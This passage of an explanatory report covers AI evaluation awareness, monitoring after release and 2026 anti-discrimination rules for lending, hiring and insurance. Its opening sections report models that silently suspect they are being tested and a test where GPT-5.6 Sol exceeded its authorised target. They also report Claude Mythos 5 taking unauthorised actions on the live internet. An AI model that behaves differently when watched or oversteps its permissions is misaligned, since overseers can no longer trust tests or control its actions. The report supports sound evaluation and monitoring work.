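Li and colleagues found that the earlier replies can still contain clues. They had models rewrite up to nine of the most recent messages in each conversation. Which model had produced the original conversation still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed, and this share did not fall steadily as the models rewrote more messages. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the one being tested. A developer can do this more easily than an outside auditor, who rarely has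 access to a company's records of real use.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a set of challenging requests, some drawn from actual use and others written by people trying to provoke harmful behaviour. It also tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target, basing the test on an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

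When a test is based on a real incident, we know the situation can arise. Astra may still have recognised it as a test, so the warning in its system card is relevant here. Even if a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%, which could still mean up to about 10,000 failures in a million similar real tasks.

### Measuring awareness inside the model

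Internal measurements can detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. The Roborhythms blog post *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026) reports that, according to the tool, Claude suspected a test in 26% of problems from a standard programming benchmark, 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, and less than 1% of real conversations. None of these suspicions appeared in Claude's visible reasoning, so an auditor who relied on that reasoning would have missed them.

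Such readings show only that the difference can be recovered. Li and colleagues cite several studies that also strengthened or removed the internal directions associated with test awareness, which changed how models behaved on safety tests. Instead of removing every cue from the test, a developer can suppress the model's response to the cues, much as Karvonen and Marks did with race, with the same risk of side effects.

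Li and colleagues designed their method to work without access to a model's internals, so that outside auditors can use it on commercial models. But the method relies on the model to answer honestly when asked whether it recognises a test, and no one has yet verified that models do.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring real use avoids the problem of realism because the situations are real. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Its safety argument therefore also relies on monitoring how staff use the models inside the company and on measures that block some actions before they take effect.

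A developer's assessment can change when a model's behaviour has real consequences, as happened that summer. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and it was running without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed this and an earlier incident partly to failures of operational security and partly to the model's behaviour, including "motivated reasoning".

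In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. The incidents suggest that earlier tests had made the company too confident, but they happened during testing, so they are not evidence that monitoring after release works. Anthropic has since introduced more thorough monitoring and a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models beyond their system cards.

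Monitoring may detect a failure only after the harm has occurred. It also depends on the developer running the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot see how they use it or withdraw every copy. Filtering training data is most valuable for these models, because each copy lacks the removed knowledge unless someone retrains it or supplies the information at run time.

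## Which approach do laws now require?

American and European laws ask for different kinds of proof, and in 2026 US federal agencies moved sharply away from testing outcomes. Under the main federal credit rule, a lender now has to keep race and sex out of its model and must not choose proxies for them on purpose. The same lender can still break the Fair Housing Act or a state law if its mortgage decisions harm one group without good reason. In December 2026, the main rules were:

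| Rule | What the check covers | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit rule (Regulation B) | Protected attributes used as variables, and proxies chosen on purpose | Federal agencies and courts | In force since 21 July 2026; two lawsuits filed |
| US Fair Housing Act | Intent, and unjustified effects on a group | Mainly courts | In force |
| New Jersey disparate-impact rule | Unjustified effects on a group | State civil rights agency and courts | Adopted December 2025; mortgage bankers have sued |
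| Colorado insurance law | Effects of outside data and models on different groups | Insurers, supervised by the state | Passed in 2021 |
| Colorado AI act | Originally, care to prevent discrimination; now mainly notices and explanations | Companies, supervised by the attorney general | Replaced in May 2026; new version due in January 2027 |
| New York City hiring law | Selection rates by sex and race | Auditor hired by the employer | Enforced since July 2023 |
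| Illinois hiring law | Discriminatory effects, and postcodes used as proxies | State civil rights agency and courts | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Training data, testing and documentation | Developers, supervised by national regulators | Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone to December 2027 |
| EU ban on sex-based insurance prices | Sex as a pricing input | National regulators and courts | In force since 21 December 2012 |
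| Frontier-model laws in three states | Safety documents and incident reports | State officials, plus outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 | California in force; New York and Illinois start in January 2027 |

### The federal move away from outcomes

The Supreme Court first accepted disparate-impact claims in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the case about aptitude tests for promotion. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), agencies were to give disparate-impact cases low priority and review pending investigations, lawsuits and settlements that relied on the theory. The attorney general was to repeal or amend the disparate-impact rules for programmes that receive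 federal money.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the agencies had to change their own rules and enforcement. The most important change for lenders came on 22 April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which amends the regulation that puts the credit act into practice. Since 1977, the regulation had recognised an "effects test", which allowed claims of disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. The new rule states instead that the act provides no such test. It took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

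The legal argument is mostly about how to read a few phrases in the statutes. Federal employment law bans practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker because of race, and the Fair Housing Act bans actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Supreme Court has read both phrases to cover the effects of an action. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" a protected attribute, which the CFPB reads to cover only motive.

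Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report that said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. They also noted that the act bases punitive damages partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The bureau answered that Congress votes on statutes, not reports, and that intentional conduct has degrees.

The opponents' best argument may rest on the section of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans. That section has no phrase about effects either, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. The bureau replies that a neighbouring clause, which the credit act lacks, protects appraisers who consider factors other than race, and that this exemption would be pointless if the housing act covered only intentional discrimination.

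The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit act allows disparate-impact claims. By the bureau's count, two federal appeals courts had accepted such claims and two more had assumed without deciding that they were possible. The Justice Department sided with the bureau in a June opinion, *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026).

### Proxies that nobody chose

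The new credit rule still bans neutral-looking criteria that serve as proxies for a protected attribute if someone "designed or applied" them intending to help or harm people because of that attribute. A credit-scoring system still may not use any protected attribute except age as an input variable, and it may not count an elderly applicant's age against her. The CFPB adds that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment".

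Consider the 67-year-old mortgage applicant again, but suppose she wants a car loan, so that the Fair Housing Act doesn't apply. The lender has her purchase log, which reveals her age. Under the credit act, the position is roughly this:

| What the lender did | Before 21 July 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Marked her down for her age | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Added the purchase log in order to identify older applicants and charge them more | Unlawful | Unlawful |
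| Added the log to improve accuracy, after which the model learned to infer age and charge more for it | Lawful only if the lender had a business need that no less harmful practice could meet as well | Lawful |
| Discovered this and kept the model | Same test as above | Depends on why the lender kept it |

A lender that added the log to find older applicants and one that added it for accuracy could end up with the same inputs, model and prices. An auditor can't tell them apart by reading the list of columns, comparing prices or examining the model's internal calculations. The legal difference is what the lender's staff intended, so the auditor has to look at design notes, messages and the reasons the staff gave for choosing the data, the target and the final model.

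The hardest case is a lender that discovers its model harms older applicants and keeps using it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that knowing about a harmful effect does not amount to intending it, because the decision-maker must have acted "because of" the effect and not merely "in spite of" it. If courts apply that standard to the credit act, a lender would probably be safe if it kept the model because it predicts default well, but not if it kept the model because it drives older applicants away.

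Outcome tests may still provide evidence of intent. If a lender had two equally accurate models, chose the one with a much larger gap between age groups, and couldn't explain why, a court might infer that it wanted the gap. One industry group told the CFPB that parts of a disparate-impact case could be useful evidence of intent. Other industry commenters asked the bureau to state that a statistical gap alone proves nothing. The bureau declined, leaving courts to decide what evidence is enough.

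The rule also gives lenders a reason not to look for proxies, because a lender that never tests its model has no record of knowing that the model infers age. Regulation B still provides for self-tests, but when lenders asked for assurance that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own decisions, the bureau said that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Many commenters had warned that intent is especially hard to prove when AI models make the decisions. The bureau answered that if neutral policies with unequal effects are lawful, that is "a choice of Congress". It also said that liability for effects could discourage lenders from using AI to expand access to credit.

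Two groups of plaintiffs have sued. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first case in May 2026 in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Its co-plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, companies that help lenders test for discrimination and so have a commercial interest in outcome tests. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced the second case on 29 October. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed it in the federal district court in Massachusetts. They are challenging the end of the effects test, new limits on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying.

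### Trade, jobs and housing

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further on 7 August 2026, when it announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context. It had used the theory against several car dealers, under the credit act and its general power to stop unfair business practices. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* concludes that neither law allows such claims. The commission will still bring cases of intentional discrimination, including cases where a company uses a neutral policy as a pretext. Both commissioners voted for the statement. The FTC also agreed to relax some obligations in three earlier settlements.

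The statement criticises both the legal theory and the methods of outcome testing. It calls BISG "dodgy" because of its high error rates for racial minorities, and lists the 0.8 threshold for selection-rate ratios among "suspect methodologies". BISG's errors can hide a gap as well as exaggerate one, so they are a reason to measure race better rather than to think that measured gaps are false.

In employment, the federal position is less settled. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. AGG's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* explains that the opinion doesn't change the Civil Rights Act or court precedents, so workers can still sue over unequal effects. An employer that tests its hiring software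 may therefore attract criticism from the government, while one that doesn't may lose a private lawsuit, which Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes as a difficult choice.

The credit rule also leaves the Fair Housing Act and state disparate-impact laws unchanged (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). The federal housing department has also reduced its role because it thinks courts should decide what the Act means, according to Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind*. But the Supreme Court's 2015 decision still binds lower courts. So if a bank uses the same model for car loans and mortgages, federal law requires it to justify unequal effects only for the mortgages.

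### Do outcome rules force lenders to consider race?

New Jersey moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. In December 2025, its civil rights agency adopted a rule that sets out how disparate-impact claims work under the state's Law Against Discrimination, including in lending, jobs and housing. Under the rule, which covers automated decisions, a practice with unequal effects is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate need and no less discriminatory alternative would meet that need.

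Mortgage bankers have sued over the rule, arguing that it pushes lenders to consider race in their decisions. Federal agencies make the same argument. The FTC says companies can reliably avoid disparate-impact claims only by balancing their results by race. It relies on Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote in the New Haven firefighters' case that such laws place "a racial thumb on the scales". The argument is that if the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, the government can't pressure private companies to do so either.

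Suppose a mortgage lender has two models that predict default equally well. Neither receives race.

| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| Model B | 58% | 49% | 0.84 |

Under New Jersey's rule, the lender would struggle to defend model A, because model B meets the same need with a smaller gap. If the lender switches to B, it will judge every applicant by the same formula without looking at anyone's race. But it will have chosen that formula because of its racial results, and it will refuse a few white applicants whom it would have approved under A. Scalia's objection applies to that choice, which defenders of outcome rules see as an ordinary decision to avoid unnecessary harm.

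When the CFPB raised the same concern, opponents of the credit rule replied that the bureau had offered no examples of lenders considering protected attributes to avoid liability. They also argued that credit differs from university admissions, because approving one applicant doesn't usually mean rejecting another, and that disparate-impact law doesn't require any particular result. The Supreme Court limited such claims in 2015, when it ruled that a disparate-impact claim must fail if the plaintiff can't identify a policy that caused the gap.

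The pressure on lenders to equalise approval rates depends on whether courts and regulators accept their business reasons for using a model. If a lender can safely keep a model that predicts default better than the alternatives, it has no need to aim for equal rates. The FTC argues that this defence gives little protection in practice, and cites legal scholars who say that employers act as though it didn't exist. Neither side has measured whether companies behave this way. The objection seems strongest against fixed numerical targets, such as those in Meta's 2022 settlement, and weaker against rules that let a company explain its results.

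The dispute may spread beyond New Jersey's courts. Trump's order also told the attorney general to determine whether federal authority overrides state laws on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

### Testing insurers and employers

Colorado's 2021 insurance law combines a rule on inputs with one on outcomes. It covers outside data about customers, such as shopping habits and social media activity, and the models that use it. An insurer discriminates unfairly if the data or model is correlated with a protected attribute and leads to worse results for people with that attribute, and if the difference is larger than the link to insurance costs can justify. Neither a correlation nor a gap in prices is enough on its own to ban an input.

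In 2023, the state's insurance regulator drafted a test that would have life insurers estimate applicants' race with a version of BISG that includes first names. If approval rates differed significantly between racial groups, by at least 5 percentage points, the insurer would have to investigate which variables were responsible. The test avoids the main weakness of approving inputs one at a time because it starts with their combined effect, but it still depends on the accuracy of the racial estimates.

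Colorado's better-known AI act, passed in 2024, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people, and to assess each system's impact. The legislature postponed the act in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new version mainly requires a company to tell people when it uses automated decisions and to explain unfavourable ones. It no longer requires the company to show that it has looked for discrimination.

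New York City has the clearest requirement for an outcome test. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor check it every year. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no passing mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help a rejected applicant who sues under another law.

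Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer without a published report is breaking the law or has no such tool.

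Enforcement has also been weak, which makes the required outcome test less useful. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

An Illinois law in force since January 2026 combines both approaches in one provision. It bans employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against workers, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected attribute. Under the postcode ban, as under the limits on Facebook's audience tool, a model can still learn other proxies, so the ban on discriminatory effects probably matters more. The law also doesn't ban every use of postcodes. If an employer used them to estimate travel time, a court would have to decide whether they were also acting as a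 proxy for race.

### Europe's rules on data

The EU's AI Act concentrates on how developers build a system. It classes hiring tools, credit scoring, and life and health insurance pricing as high-risk. Developers of these systems must use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce those biases.

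Requiring representative data is a broader form of input certification than deleting a column. It would help when a hospital's model had been trained on too few Black patients, for example. But it can't stop a model from learning an accurate link between age and loan default, because representative data will contain that link. The Act partly covers this problem by requiring developers to document how they measured possible discriminatory effects, but it sets no maximum gap between groups. Developers of hiring and credit systems usually carry out the assessment themselves.

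Developers may need to know people's race to find out whether a system is biased, but European data protection law normally restricts the use of information on race, religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act therefore allows developers of high-risk systems to use this information to detect and correct bias, though only when strictly necessary and when other data, including artificial data, would not work. They must limit access to the information, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age are not restricted in this way, so developers could already test for bias by sex or age more easily.

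The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them and extending the permission to use sensitive data to other AI systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties for hiring, credit and similar uses to December 2027. Until then, people who suspect discrimination have to rely mainly on older equality and data protection laws.

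### What happened when Europe banned sex in insurance pricing

One of those older laws gives a rare example of how an input ban affects prices. Insurers in many EU countries used to charge men and women different premiums. An exception in a 2004 equality directive allowed this if statistics supported the difference. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged the exception, and in March 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that the exception conflicted with the directive's aim of equal treatment. Insurers had to stop using sex to set prices in new contracts from 21 December 2012.

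The ruling barred insurers from using sex as an input but left them free to use most inputs correlated with it. In its guidance on the ruling, the European Commission said that car insurers could still charge more for powerful engines, even though men were more likely to drive such cars. It said they could not use a driver's height or weight, which had no plausible link to accidents except through sex. Bartlett and colleagues later drew a similar distinction between an input that measures a legitimate target and one that serves mainly as a proxy.

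In Britain, the gap between men's and women's average car insurance premiums grew after the ban. *How an EU gender equality ruling widened inequality* (Collinson, 2017), a *Guardian* article, cites figures from the price comparison site Confused.com. Men paid an average of £27 a year more than women before the ban and £101 more four years later. These are averages for all drivers, so differences in cars, mileage, jobs and driving records may explain much of the gap. Banning the input didn't make average prices equal, though the figures don't show that the ban caused the gap to grow.

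McDonald (2015), in *Indirect Gender Discrimination and the 'Test-Achats Ruling'*, looked for proxies more directly by comparing British car insurance quotes for people in different occupations before and after the ban. Young men have many more accidents than young women, and the results suggested that insurers had begun to set young drivers' prices partly by how many men worked in their occupation. A young woman in a mostly male occupation could then pay more because of other people's sex, just as a white defendant with a criminal record received a higher risk score in Yang and Dobbie's example.

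Under the ban, insurers must now give the same quote to a man and a woman with the same car, job, address and driving record. By that definition of equal treatment, the policy worked. It failed only to make average premiums equal, which the court had not required.

### Laws on frontier models

Laws on the most capable general-purpose models mostly require documents. They do not require certified training data or a set level of behaviour. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to a summary by the trade publication The Paypers (2026). The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

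Illinois's law on frontier models also starts in 2027, and from 2028 it requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Auditors will face the problem that Guidehouse had with Meta, because what they can discover will depend on which records and tests the law and the developer let them see.
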